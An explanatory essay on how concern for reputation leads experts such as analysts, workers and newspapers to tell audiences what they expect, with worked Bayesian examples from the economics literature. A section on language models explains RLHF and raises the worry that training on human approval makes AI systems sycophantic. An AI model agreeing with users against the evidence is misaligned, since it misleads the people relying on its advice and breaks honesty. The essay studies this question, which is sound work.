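# How reputation leads experts, and perhaps AI systems, to tell people what they expect to hear

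## What does it mean for reputation to bias advice?

Many experts depend on a reputation for being right, and since the 1980s economists have studied how this can make their advice less honest. An analyst, doctor or consultant who wants to look competent may tell people what they already believe and withhold evidence against it, even when the expert has no stake in their decisions. Economists call the standard model of this behavior reputational cheap talk. The talk is "cheap" because reports are free to make, and the expert's only reward is a reputation for skill. A similar worry has since arisen about AI systems, because developers train them partly on people's opinions of their answers.

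Suppose a stock analyst follows a retail chain. Her clients all think the chain has an 80 per cent chance of a good year. She has spent a month on the supplier accounts and found late payments, which are a warning sign. She is the expert, the person with private information. A client who asks for her advice and then buys or sells is the principal, the person who acts on the advice. The clients' 80 per cent is the prior, the probability an audience gives a claim before hearing the advice. The late payments are her signal, which can mislead because sound companies sometimes pay late too.

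How far she should trust the signal depends on her ability, which here means only how likely her signal is to be informative. Suppose that half of all analysts are able and read the accounts correctly 90 per cent of the time, while the other half do so 60 per cent of the time. Nobody, including her, knows which half she belongs to, so her best guess at her own accuracy is 75 per cent. Of 100 chains like this one, 80 will have a good year, and she will mistakenly find bad signs in 20 of them. The other 20 will have a bad year, and she will find bad signs in 15 of them. That makes 35 chains with bad signs, of which 20 go on to have a good year. The late payments should therefore lower her estimate of the chance of a good year from 80 per cent to about 57 per cent, which is real news for her clients, although she still thinks they are more likely right than wrong.

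At the end of the year the chain publishes its profits and the clients compare them with her forecast. The clients are the evaluator here, though her employer or the wider labour market could also fill that role. Her reputation is their current belief that she is one of the able analysts, and it starts at 50 per cent. Bayes' rule revises this belief in light of the result by multiplying it by the chance of that result if she is able, then dividing by the overall chance of that result. Her reputation rises to 60 per cent after a correct forecast (0.5 × 0.9 ÷ 0.75) and falls to 20 per cent after a wrong one (0.5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.25).

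Reputation biases her advice if she forecasts a good year because agreeing with her clients gives her a 57 per cent chance of looking right, while reporting what the accounts suggested gives her only 43 per cent. The example is a small version of a model in *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), which opens with an analyst and an investor and applies the same reasoning to consultants, company directors and politicians. The revisions to 60 and 20 per cent are correct only if the clients take her report at face value. If they suspected her of forecasting a good year whatever she found, a correct forecast would leave her reputation at 50 per cent.

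The motive is harder to isolate in real cases than in a constructed example. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office, in *Evaluation of Run-Up to Crisis* (2011), found that the International Monetary Fund, which monitors its member countries' economies, fell short in warning them about the risks that led to the financial crisis of 2007. Part of the explanation came from the staff. Common Dreams, in *Some Market Discipline for Economists* (2011), quoted the evaluators' finding that several senior people thought strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", and that views tended to "gravitate toward the middle". This testimony about motives was given after the event, and it does not establish that any particular economist withheld contrary evidence. It also does not show what the staff were afraid of, which may have been looking incompetent or simply displeasing bosses who disliked dissent.

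### Other reasons for telling people what they expect

Suppose the analyst's bank earns fees from selling the chain's shares. She now wants her clients to buy, so her advice has an ordinary conflict of interest. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the classic account of this problem. A better-informed sender reports to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both. If the two want different things, the sender cannot credibly pass on everything she knows. A client who knows that the analyst gains from a high valuation will discount any exact figure she names, and she will inflate it in anticipation. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible values into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth falls in. The receiver does better as the two parties' preferences come closer together, provided that they settle on the most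 informative equilibrium available.

Ottaviani and Sørensen, like Crawford and Sobel, find that advice is coarser than the expert's evidence, but for a different reason. Crawford and Sobel assume that the expert and the client disagree over the decision. Ottaviani and Sørensen's expert does not care what the client does. Her incentive to misreport comes from how an evaluator will infer her skill from the report and the outcome together. The direction of the bias also differs. An analyst with fees at stake talks the shares up to everybody, while an analyst protecting her reputation will, in most of the worked examples, lean upward with optimistic clients and downward with gloomy ones. Abolishing the fees would remove the conflict of interest but not the reputational problem.

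When evaluators have stakes of their own, a bad reputation may have little to do with ability. Before the Iraq war, American intelligence relied on a defector code-named "Curveball", whose story of mobile biological weapons laboratories turned out to be false. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* that CIA analysts lost their jobs for arguing after the war that the agency should admit its mistake. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), one of them was accused by his office director of "making waves" and of being "biased", and it interprets the episode as management protecting an assessment that the White House had used heavily. The analyst was right, but that did not help him. In the retail example, a correct forecast always raises the analyst's standing, however unwelcome it was when she made it. When being proved right does not help, the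 pressure on advice probably comes from something other than a concern for looking competent.

Flattery is different because the flatterer wants to be liked. Psychologists call this behaviour ingratiation, and one form of it is opinion conformity, which means voicing the views of the person one hopes to please. Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, studied it in a laboratory experiment where three workers performed a task and a manager chose which of them received the higher payment. The manager could see each worker's performance and also their opinions on artistic taste and public policy, which had no bearing on the task. When workers could revise their stated opinions after learning the manager's, a majority did so. To measure how much of this was strategic, the experimenters ran another version in which payments were assigned at random. Some workers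 still conformed, which suggests that they simply liked to agree, but most of the conformity in the main experiment was strategic. Managers rewarded agreement, though less when they knew that workers could have adjusted their views.

Nobody in that laboratory needed to believe that a worker who shared the manager's taste in art was better at the job. This gives a rough test for telling the motives apart. A flatterer can gain by agreeing about anything, including matters that involve no skill and will never be settled by an outcome, whereas the analyst gains only because agreeing makes her seem to have good information.

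Sometimes the expert agrees with the audience because the evidence does. In the retail example, the analyst finds good signs in 65 chains out of 100, and 60 of those go on to have a good year, so good signs should raise her confidence from 80 to about 92 per cent. She is doing her job when she then forecasts a good year. An entirely honest analyst would confirm her clients' view 65 times in 100 and a completely biased one would do so every time, so an observer can't tell from a single agreeable forecast which of them made it. Even after finding the late payments, she could truthfully say that she expects a good year, since she puts the chance at 57 per cent, but it would be dishonest to let her clients go on believing it is 80. To detect this, an observer needs either a long run of forecasts or access to her private evidence, and Ottaviani and Sørensen remark that researchers can rarely get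 such evidence.

### Where the idea came from

People suspected that reputation biases advice before there was a formal theory of it. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes described the long-term investor who must answer to committees, boards or banks and whose decisions are bound to look eccentric to average opinion. If he succeeds, he only confirms the general belief that he is rash, and if he fails, he gets little mercy. As a result, Keynes wrote, "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." Keynes's committee is harsher than the clients in the retail example, who give credit for a forecast that comes true, because it judges whether a decision was conventional and mostly ignores the result.

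The formal theory began with an argument about effort. In 1980 the economist Eugene Fama proposed that managers would work hard without any contract tying pay to results, because their results would affect what they could later earn in the labour market. Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), which economists had known since the early 1980s, turned this into what they now call the career-concerns model. A manager's output in each period is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Employers see only the output, and they pay in advance whatever they expect her to produce. A good year makes her look talented and raises her future wage, so she works harder than her current pay gives her reason to. Employers expect this extra effort and allow for it when they judge her talent, so it doesn't mislead them. But she has to keep it up, because if she stopped, they would mistake the lower output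 for a lack of talent.

The incentive is strongest early in a career, when employers know least. If talent never changes, employers eventually learn it and effort fades. If talent drifts over time, employers always have more to learn, and effort settles at a steady level. That level is efficient only when the manager values future pay as highly as present pay, so Fama was right only under narrow conditions. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in this part of the paper, but the results stay qualitatively the same.

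Reputation looks worse in the paper's second half, which deals with judgment. A manager privately learns how likely a project is to succeed if she is talented; if she is not, the odds are even. The firm would gain as much from a success as it would lose from a failure, so it wants her to go ahead whenever the odds are better than even. Suppose employers think there is a 50 per cent chance that she is talented, and expect her to follow the firm's rule. By Bayes' rule, a success then raises her reputation to 60 per cent and a failure lowers it to 33. If a project is only slightly better than a coin toss, going ahead would leave her at about 47 per cent on average. She stays at 50 if she claims to have found nothing worth doing, which no one can check, so she turns the project down.

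Once employers realise that a manager drops marginal projects, they expect better odds from the ones she does propose, and a failure counts against her more heavily. She then drops the next weakest project too, and the same reasoning rules out each remaining one until the only equilibrium is no investment. Holmström did not claim that real firms are in this position. Managers who know that they are undervalued might take risks to prove themselves, and gambling on one's reputation becomes attractive if the rewards for talent rise steeply enough.

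Ottaviani and Sørensen credit this part of Holmström's paper with the first model in which abler people have more precise information and the market judges them on how they use it. Holmström's manager can avoid being judged by not starting a project, since it then can't fail. The retail analyst will be judged against the year's profits, which come out whatever she tells her clients, so she has to think about which answer is more likely to match them.

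### Language models and human approval

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, which makes it fluent but not a useful adviser. They then show people pairs of responses to the same request and record which one each person prefers. They use these records, called preference data, to train a second program, the reward model, which gives each response a numerical score to predict which of two responses people would prefer. In the usual formulation, the prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response about 73 per cent of the time.

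In the last step, the reward model takes the place of the people. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, generally with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because the scores are based on people's choices, they may be a fair guide to correctness where people could check the responses, but elsewhere they also reflect whatever else made one response look better than the other, possibly including the fact that it agreed with them.

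Sycophancy, in an AI system, is agreement with or praise of a user that the facts or sound judgment do not warrant. An AI system that confirms a correct belief is not being sycophantic, and neither is the analyst who says the accounts look healthy when they do. The word describes the answer, whatever its cause, so it covers behaviour that in a person might come from flattery, concern for reputation or an honest mistake. Some of the terms used for the analyst also apply to AI. The user who asks for advice is the principal, and the evaluator may be a paid rater or the same user pressing a button to approve. It is much less clear what corresponds to reputation, since a language model has no career and no employer assessing its talent from year to year.

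When does wanting to look competent lead an expert to say what the audience expects? Does training on human approval lead AI systems to do the same? Which arrangements get more honest advice from experts and AI systems?

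## Why would an expert who wants to look competent repeat what the audience believes?

The retail example follows the same sequence as Ottaviani and Sørensen's model. The expert sees her signal and sends a report, and the evaluator revises the expert's reputation after the truth is known. The expert can't prove what her signal was, and in the basic version of the model she, like the analyst, doesn't know how able she is.

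The retail chain publishes its profits whatever the analyst says. But Camara's *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* covers cases where the advice affects how much the public later learns, so an expert can make her own record harder to check.

How the evaluator interprets a report depends on what he thinks the expert is doing. Ottaviani and Sørensen therefore suppose that he expects honesty, and ask whether honesty is then the expert's best choice. If it is, there is a truth-telling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which she reports her signal and the evaluator correctly expects her to. If she would do better by lying, a rational evaluator has no reason to keep trusting her.

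### Good signs and bad signs

To simplify the arithmetic in the retail example, suppose that the able half of analysts always read the accounts correctly, while the rest are right only 50 per cent of the time. An analyst who doesn't know which group she belongs to is still right 75 per cent of the time, so late payments still lower the chance of a good year from 80 to 57 per cent. Only the effects on her reputation change. If the clients expect honesty, a correct forecast raises her reputation from 50 to 67 per cent (0.5 × 1 ÷ 0.75), and a wrong one lowers it to zero, because an able analyst is never wrong.

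She has found late payments. If she forecasts a bad year, she has a 43 per cent chance of being right, so her expected reputation is 0.43 × 0.67, or 0.29. If she forecasts a good year, it is 0.57 × 0.67, or 0.38, so she does better by agreeing with her clients.

Both figures are below the 0.50 she started with, because the late payments are bad news about her as well as about the chain. An able analyst finds bad signs only when a bad year is coming, which happens 20 per cent of the time, while a guesser finds them half the time. An analyst who finds bad signs in a chain that everybody thinks healthy should therefore lower her estimate of the probability that she is able to 29 per cent. An honest report would lead her clients to the same estimate, so by forecasting a good year she hides evidence about herself as well as about the chain. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) describes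 this lean towards the prior as a hedge against the risk that the report and the outcome will disagree.

If the clients had put the chance of a good year at 60 per cent, the late payments would have lowered it to 33 per cent. Honesty would then give the analyst an expected reputation of 0.44, and conforming only 0.22. The table gives the same calculation for other priors, always for an analyst who has found bad signs and whose clients expect her to be honest.

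| Clients' prior for a good year | Chance of a good year given bad signs | Expected reputation if she reports a bad year | Expected reputation if she reports a good year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 60% | 33% | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 57% | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 75% | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The switch comes at 75 per cent, which is also the analyst's average accuracy. To see why, let *t* be her ability, the chance that her signal is real and not a coin toss, and let E[t] be its average given what everyone believes about her. A real signal is always right and a coin toss is right half the time, so her signal is right with probability (1 + E[t])/2. In the example E[t] is 0.5, which gives 75 per cent. Let *q* be the prior probability of a good year.

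A correct forecast earns her the same reputation whichever way she forecast, so she picks the report that is more likely to be right. Having seen bad signs, she will report them if

(1 − q)(1 + E[t])/2 ≥ q(1 − E[t])/2.

The left side is the chance that a bad year is coming and she sees bad signs. The right side is the chance that a good year is coming and she sees bad signs by mistake. Multiplying out and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves q ≤ (1 + E[t])/2. The same steps for an analyst who has seen good signs give q ≥ (1 − E[t])/2. She is therefore willing to report either signal honestly when

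(1 − E[t])/2 ≤ q ≤ (1 + E[t])/2.

An expert can be honest as long as her audience is no surer of its opinion than she is of her signal. The range of audience opinion over which this holds widens as E[t] rises, so more able experts have more room to dissent. If clients thought there was a 70 per cent chance that the analyst was able, her average accuracy would be 85 per cent, and even with a prior of 80 per cent she would expect a reputation of 0.48 from reporting the late payments and 0.34 from hiding them. An analyst with only a 10 per cent chance of being able could be honest only about chains whose prospects were between 45 and 55 per cent. These results depend on the ability that she and her clients agree on. An expert who privately knows that she is good also has a reason to take bolder positions, to show her ability.

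Clients who suspect the analyst of hiding bad signs strengthen her incentive to do so. Suppose the prior is 80 per cent and they suspect that analysts who find bad signs admit it only half the time. A correct forecast of a good year now raises her reputation only to 57 per cent, because some of those forecasts come from guessers who saw bad signs and hid them. A wrong one lowers it to 40 per cent instead of zero, because an able analyst might have seen the trouble and kept quiet. Conforming now gives her an expected reputation of about 50 per cent, while dissent still gives her 29 per cent.

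The only equilibrium left is pooling, in which the expert says the same thing whatever her signal. Every analyst forecasts a good year, so clients learn nothing and no analyst's reputation changes. An analyst who forecast a bad year wouldn't improve hers either, because Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that clients would read an unexpected report the same way as an expected one.

Pooling is also possible when the prior is moderate, because if clients ignore everything analysts say, an analyst gains nothing from honesty or from lying. With a prior of 60 per cent there is an equilibrium between honesty and pooling, in which an analyst who sees bad signs admits it about four times in seven. Honesty is therefore possible only when the condition holds, and even then it is not guaranteed. The condition's prediction is still testable, and in the experiment reported in *Looking into Crystal Balls*,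 subjects did report more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain.

Experts who care about their reputation give worthless advice when the audience's prior is concentrated enough, whereas advisers with a stake in the decision do so when their conflict of interest is severe enough (*Learning from Experts*, 2008). An analyst with no shares to sell can therefore be useless to a client simply because the client is already confident.

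### When evidence comes in degrees

Evidence usually comes in degrees. The analyst may find one late payment or forty, so she can shade her report slightly instead of reversing it. If she could see only a good or a bad signal, lying would mean reporting the opposite of what she saw, which would help her look competent only if the prior strongly favored one outcome. When signals vary continuously, shading the report slightly in one direction or the other would nearly always help.

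Suppose an analyst's clients expect a chain's profits to grow by 4 per cent, the accounts point to 10 per cent, and the two figures deserve equal weight. Her best estimate is 7 per cent. If she forecasts 7 and her clients assume she is being honest, they will infer that she read the accounts as pointing to 10. But she expects growth of around 7, and if that is what happens, they will decide that her reading was three points out. She would prefer them to think she had read the accounts as pointing to 7, and she can achieve that by forecasting 5.5, which is closer to what they already expected.

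Clients who understood this would learn to read 5.5 to mean that the accounts pointed to 10. She would then have to forecast 4.75 to make them think the accounts pointed to 7. Each time they corrected for her shading, she would have a reason to shade further, so there is no stable way to read her exact forecasts.

Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that reputation always pulls reports towards the expected value when the prior is symmetric with a single peak and signals scatter symmetrically around the truth, with better experts' signals landing closer. This happens because an extreme report looks too much like the product of a noisy signal. They also prove, more generally, that full honesty is "generically" impossible when signals vary smoothly and carry information about ability. "Generically" means that if honesty is an equilibrium for a particular prior and way of rewarding reputation, an arbitrarily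 small change to them can destroy it, and where honesty fails, it still fails after any small enough change.

An expert generally shades her report in whatever way makes the report and the outcome, taken together, look more like the work of someone able. This usually means leaning towards what people expect, which isn't always the cautious choice. In the companion paper *Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), an expert whose audience is strongly convinced of one outcome wants to overstate her evidence for it, even when that evidence already points that way. For example, an analyst with mildly encouraging accounts would describe them to optimistic clients as excellent.

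The companion paper works with a signal that runs from −1 to 1. Its sign shows which way the evidence points and its size shows how strongly. The expert cannot be fully honest, and she can convey at most two messages, such as "up" and "down". If a chain is equally likely to have a good or a bad year and E[t] is 0.5, analysts with favourable signals privately put the chance of a good year anywhere between 50 and 75 per cent. They all say "up", so the clients settle on 62.5 per cent and cannot tell weak favourable evidence from strong.

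She could add a third message, "strongly up", but a strong report hurts her more if it proves wrong than it helps her if it proves right. An analyst on the border between "up" and "strongly up" therefore always prefers the milder one. Wherever the clients put the border, analysts just above it move down, so no border is stable. If her bank printed five grades from "strong buy" to "strong sell", clients in this model would learn no more than they would from two.

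Even advice limited to two messages breaks down easily. In the version with two possible outcomes and E[t] at 0.5, advice carries no information once the prior goes above about 50.7 per cent or below 49.3 per cent. If signs could only be good or bad, the same expert could be honest up to a prior of 75 per cent. The difference comes from analysts with faint evidence, which even a slight lean in the prior can outweigh. When the prior leans towards "up", those with faint bad signs switch to saying "up". Clients must then take "down" to mean strong evidence, which makes it riskier to say, so more analysts abandon it. Beyond a prior of two-thirds, no expert is credible in this version, however good her reputation.

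A better reputation widens the range of priors at which an expert can say something useful, but it doesn't always make what she says more useful. Ottaviani and Sørensen compare experts with average abilities of 0.50 and 0.49 when the prior is 50.5 per cent. In the equilibria they select, hearing "up" raises the audience's belief to 67.058 per cent if it comes from the better expert and 67.072 per cent if it comes from the weaker one. A client who needs a level of confidence between those two figures before acting would therefore act only on the weaker expert's advice. This tiny gap arises because the two experts draw the line between "up" and "down" in different places.

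The limit of two messages depends on the form of the signal, and Ottaviani and Sørensen call the result "quite special". In their example with three messages, uninformed experts are more likely to get extreme signals, so a moderate report looks better. The complete collapse under a strong prior also requires signals of limited strength. If signals follow a bell curve, so that very strong evidence is always possible, an expert can always tell her audience whether her evidence lies above or below what they expected. The limit of two messages still holds if she also cares about the quality of the client's decision, provided she cares enough about her reputation.

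### Where honesty survives

Apart from the case of two signals and a moderate prior, Ottaviani and Sørensen find honesty only in rather artificial settings. In one of them, a signal is either exactly right or worthless. For example, a geologist's instrument might show either the precise depth of an oil deposit or a random number, and she can't tell which. Any depth other than the reading has practically no chance of being exactly right, even if it is only a metre closer to what the client expects. She therefore reports the reading, however odd it looks.

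Experts also remain honest when the audience has no prior expectation. Ottaviani and Sørensen model the truth as a point on a circle, with every point equally likely, as if a forecaster had to predict the direction of tomorrow's wind in a place where every direction is equally common. Her best guess is then her signal, and she gains nothing by reporting anything else.

Some of an expert's evidence may take no skill to obtain. Suppose a supplier tells an analyst a sales figure over the telephone, and she also forms her own judgment of whether the managers are hiding something. If her clients learn nothing from her judgment, her reputation doesn't change, so she has no reason to lie about the sales figure. But if clients do learn something from her judgment, the figure matters to her because it changes what they expect and therefore how her judgment will look. She is then tempted to misreport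 the figure too.

All of this concerns one expert who reports once. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) cites Klein and Mylovanov (2017) for the point that a long series of reports can restore truthful behaviour. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a receiver who chooses between two speakers can undo the pull towards the audience's prior belief.

### What the audience loses

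A rational audience is not misled on average. When every analyst forecasts a good year whatever the signs, clients know it and still put the chance at 80 per cent. They are right, since 80 of every 100 such chains do have a good year. If the analysts were honest, clients would put the chance at 92 per cent for the 65 chains with good signs and 57 per cent for the 35 with bad signs, which also averages 80. Without that honesty, clients can't tell the two groups apart.

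This can cost them money even though a good year is likelier in both groups. Suppose a share earns its buyer £1 after a good year and loses £2 after a bad one. A client who buys one share in each of the 100 chains makes £80 on the good years and loses £40 on the bad ones, a profit of £40. With honest advice, she would buy only the 65 with good signs, of which 60 have a good year and 5 a bad one, for a profit of £50. A client who only had to guess which kind of year was likelier would lose nothing, since she would guess a good year with or without honest advice.

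Similarly, when analysts are partly honest, clients who hear "up" settle on the average belief of all the analysts who would say it. They end up too confident about some chains and not confident enough about others, and the errors cancel out. Ottaviani and Sørensen infer from this that a bias in a single direction cannot last in equilibrium. A statistical check of experts' forecasts against outcomes could therefore find no bias even while the experts were withholding a good deal of information. The evidence of withholding would be that the experts' private information still helped predict the outcome after accounting for their forecasts.

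That protection disappears if the audience is naive. Clients who took every forecast of a good year at face value would put the chance of one at 92 per cent when it was really 80. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that when evaluators are not fully rational, the temptation to shade reports may explain actual behaviour better than the equilibrium does.

The expert gains nothing overall from her caution once her clients allow for it. If they are naive, always forecasting a good year gives her an expected reputation of 0.53 before she sees any accounts, compared with 0.50 for honesty. If they allow for her caution, her expected reputation is 0.50 either way. The same holds whenever her reward rises in proportion to her reputation, because by Bayes' rule her forecasts cannot change a rational evaluator's opinion of her on average. She would be no worse off in an honest equilibrium, and her clients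 would be better off. Future employers also lose from her caution, because an able analyst and a guesser who give the same forecasts end up with the same reputation.

### When the client ignores the advice

Advice can be informative without changing what the listener does. For example, a client who buys whenever a good year is more likely than not will buy whether the chance is 57 or 80 per cent. In *Reputational cheap talk versus prior information*, Vong (2025) models a receiver who wants to match his action to the truth and a sender who wants to appear informed, even at the receiver's expense. Considering only equilibria in which the reports carry some information, Vong finds that the receiver relies on prior information alone, however well informed the sender is, if and only if that prior information is neither sufficiently noisy nor sufficiently informative.

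Someone with almost no information gains from even a crude report. Someone with moderately good information may do better without a report that the sender's concern for reputation has blurred. Surprisingly, the sender becomes worth listening to again when the receiver's prior information is very good. Vong describes the receiver's information and the sender's communication as complements, meaning that a well-informed receiver gets better communication out of a sender who is worried about reputation.

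This is compatible with the finding that a strong prior stops the expert from reporting informatively, because the two results answer different questions. Ottaviani and Sørensen ask whether an informative report is possible at all. Vong takes equilibria where it is possible and asks whether the receiver acts on it. In a March 2026 revision with a new title, Vong says that informative equilibria are essentially unique when they exist, and puts the main claim more cautiously, saying that sufficiently precise prior information "helps restore" influential communication. How much it helps also depends on the sender's initial reputation.

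## What changes when the principal can check advice only against their own opinion?

An analyst who doubts her clients' view can gain by saying so only because the retail chain publishes its profits at the end of the year. Many questions that people ask experts never get such an answer. Nobody finds out how a company would have fared in a market it decided not to enter, and economists may still be arguing about a tax reform decades later. Without a known outcome, an evaluator can only compare the advice with what he already thinks.

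Firms often judge staff this way. Contracts can't easily cover every part of a job, so companies commonly leave promotions, raises and bonuses to the judgment of superiors (Prendergast 1999).

### Paying a worker to agree

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains how judging advice only against the principal's own opinion can produce conformity that nobody in the firm wants. Suppose a manager needs to estimate some number, such as the sales of a new product. She has a rough estimate of her own, and a worker can find a better one if he works at it. According to the Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men*, if these two estimates are all anyone will ever learn about the number, the manager can reward the worker only for coming close to hers.

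The reward encourages work because both people are trying to estimate the same number. A worker who researches it carefully will tend to get closer to both the truth and the manager's estimate. But he can also get closer to her estimate by finding out what she thinks.

Suppose the worker's evidence and the manager's estimate each differ from the true sales figure by a random error with a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared error). The worker also got a hint of the manager's estimate from her remarks in a meeting, and the hint differs from her estimate by another error with a variance of 1. The errors are independent, and nobody has other information about sales. The worker's evidence suggests sales of 10,000 units, and the hint suggests that the manager's estimate is 7,000.

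An honest worker would give the hint some weight, because the manager may know something. But the hint includes both the manager's error and the error in the hint itself, so its variance as a guide to sales is 2, compared with 1 for his evidence. The best estimate weights each source in proportion to the inverse of its variance, which gives the evidence 2/3 and the hint 1/3, so he should report 9,000.

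If he wants to match the manager, the weights are reversed. The hint differs from her estimate by one error, while his evidence differs from it by two, his own and hers. The hint therefore gets 2/3 of the weight and the evidence 1/3, so he reports 8,000. The table gives the average squared errors, in the same units as the variances, for these two reports and for the two extremes.

| What the worker reports | Weight on the hint | Gap between the report and the manager's estimate | Error if the firm uses the report as it stands | Error after the manager combines it with her own estimate |
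|---|---|---|---|---|
| His evidence alone | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| His best estimate of sales | 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| His best guess at the manager's estimate | 2/3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| The hint alone | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

A worker who does no research and repeats the hint gets as close to the manager's estimate, on average, as one who does the research and reports honestly. The best-paid worker does the research and then shifts his report toward the hint. The last column assumes that the manager corrects for this as well as she can, but she can't fully remove the hint's effect because she doesn't know exactly what he heard. If her own estimate was 7,000, his raw evidence would have moved her to 8,500, but his conforming report moves her only to 7,500.

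In the retail example, more able experts could dissent more freely, but here ability helps much less. Even a worker who knew the sales figure exactly would give the hint a weight of 1/2, because the manager pays him to match an estimate he knows contains an error. He also has a reason to spend time studying the manager instead of the market, which Overcoming Bias counts as pure waste from her point of view.

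One of Prendergast's two conclusions about how firms respond is that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. Suppose the worker in the example also dislikes giving a false estimate. If he cares as much about accuracy as about the bonus, he reports 8,500, halfway between the honest figure and the conforming one. If the firm cuts the bonus to a third of its size, he reports 8,750. Without a bonus he reports 9,000, but then his conscience is his only reason to do any research. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, also expect firms to weaken the link between pay and performance, but because supervisors can use their discretion to reward favourites.

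The other conclusion is that decisions are likely to become more centralised. In the example, an honest worker who makes the decision himself has an average squared error of 0.67, and passing the decision up to the manager would reduce the error only to 0.56. The firm might well let him decide if that saved time. If he conforms, his decision has an error of 1, the same as if the manager had decided without him, and passing it up reduces the error to 0.83. The firm then gains more from having the manager decide, even though she has worse information than an honest worker would give her.

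In *Yes Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins study employees who gather information for an investment decision while competing for a prize. They find that the competition can turn the employees into yes men, so the firm may have to offer either no prize or one that is too large.

### Could the manager avoid the problem?

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a firm does not have to choose between effort and honesty. Under an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, the worker both exerts effort and reports truthfully. In the example, a simple contract of this kind could have the manager ask the worker for his evidence and for the hint separately, work out the guess at her estimate that they imply, and pay him according to how close that guess comes. He would have no reason to lie about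 either, and he would still gain from doing research.

This weakens Prendergast's result as a claim about what is possible, but it is hard for a firm to put into practice. To combine the sources, the manager has to know how reliable each one is. She also has to get the worker to tell her openly what he thinks she believes, which he would be very reluctant to do in many offices.

In Prendergast's setting, a manager should also hide her opinion until the worker has finished his research. If she told him that her estimate was 7,000, he could report 7,000 without doing any. Overcoming Bias objects that bosses with yes men usually make their views plain. The post suggests that they want to show dominance, or that their own superiors think them incompetent if their staff disagree with them. Both explanations are conjectures, but if the second is right, each layer of a hierarchy has a reason to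 bend its reports towards the views of the layer above.

Keeping quiet has drawbacks too. De Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013), in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*, remove the motive to flatter by assuming that the worker benefits only if the manager's final estimate is close to the truth. Even then, the manager may do better to conceal what she knows, because a worker who has her information may put in less effort. But sharing it would keep him from searching in the wrong places. And once workers expect managers to hide things, they hold back effort even from a manager who truthfully says she knows nothing. De Bettignies and Zabojnik find that she would share more often if she could commit to a policy in advance, and they give the example of firms that open their financial records to staff.

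Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that markets provide the missing check because firms full of yes men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. On this view, the real problem lies in government, where no such feedback exists. Losses do discipline a firm as a whole, but a manager can rarely tell from them which of her subordinates slanted which report, and she needs to know that to reward honesty.

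### Readers who can't check the news

Prendergast's worker conforms because his pay depends directly on agreement. An audience that wants only accurate information can create the same pressure. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) shows this for news organisations, which want a reputation for accuracy because people pay more for accurate news.

Suppose readers are 75 per cent sure that a tax reform created jobs. They think half of all newspapers are excellent and always discover the truth, while the rest are ordinary and get it right 80 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such questions, the readers are right on 75, so an excellent newspaper confirms their view 75 times. An honest ordinary newspaper confirms it 65 times, 60 of them correctly and 5 by mistake. By Bayes' rule, a story that confirms the readers' view raises their estimate of the chance that the newspaper is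 excellent from 50 to 54 per cent (75 ÷ 140). A story that contradicts it lowers their estimate to 42 per cent (25 ÷ 60).

Readers can doubt a source that contradicts them without being closed-minded, because inaccurate sources contradict well-founded beliefs more often than accurate ones do. Anyone would doubt a newspaper that announced cold fusion, for example. Lord, Ross and Lepper showed in 1979 that people found studies of the death penalty more convincing, and better done, when the results supported their own position. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that this result, which many people cite as evidence that we enjoy hearing our views confirmed, fits rational readers equally well. They also cite a survey in which nearly 30 per cent of conservatives, but fewer than 15 per cent of liberals, said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported. The pattern was reversed for National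 Public Radio.

An ordinary newspaper, which in this model knows that it is ordinary, therefore has a reason to misreport findings that contradict its readers' view. It can't misreport all of them, because Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that excellent newspapers always print what they find. If ordinary ones never contradicted their readers, a contradiction would prove that a newspaper was excellent. In equilibrium, ordinary newspapers confirm the readers' view exactly as often as excellent ones do, so neither kind of story affects a newspaper's reputation. An ordinary newspaper has 35 contrary findings in 100 and misreports 10 of them, so it prints 25 contrary stories, as many as an excellent one.

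Of those 35 contrary findings, 20 are correct, so the newspaper misreports some findings that it thinks are more likely right than wrong. If readers always learned the truth later, it would report honestly, because its 80 per cent accuracy exceeds their 75 per cent confidence, which satisfies the truth-telling condition.

Even a chance that the truth will come out reduces misreporting. If it does come out, a newspaper that got the story wrong loses its whole reputation for excellence, while one that got it right gains reputation. If a newspaper's profits rise in proportion to its reputation and it shares its readers' prior, it will report every contrary finding when the truth has at least a 60 per cent chance of coming out. With a 30 per cent chance, it misreports about 6 of the 35 contrary findings.

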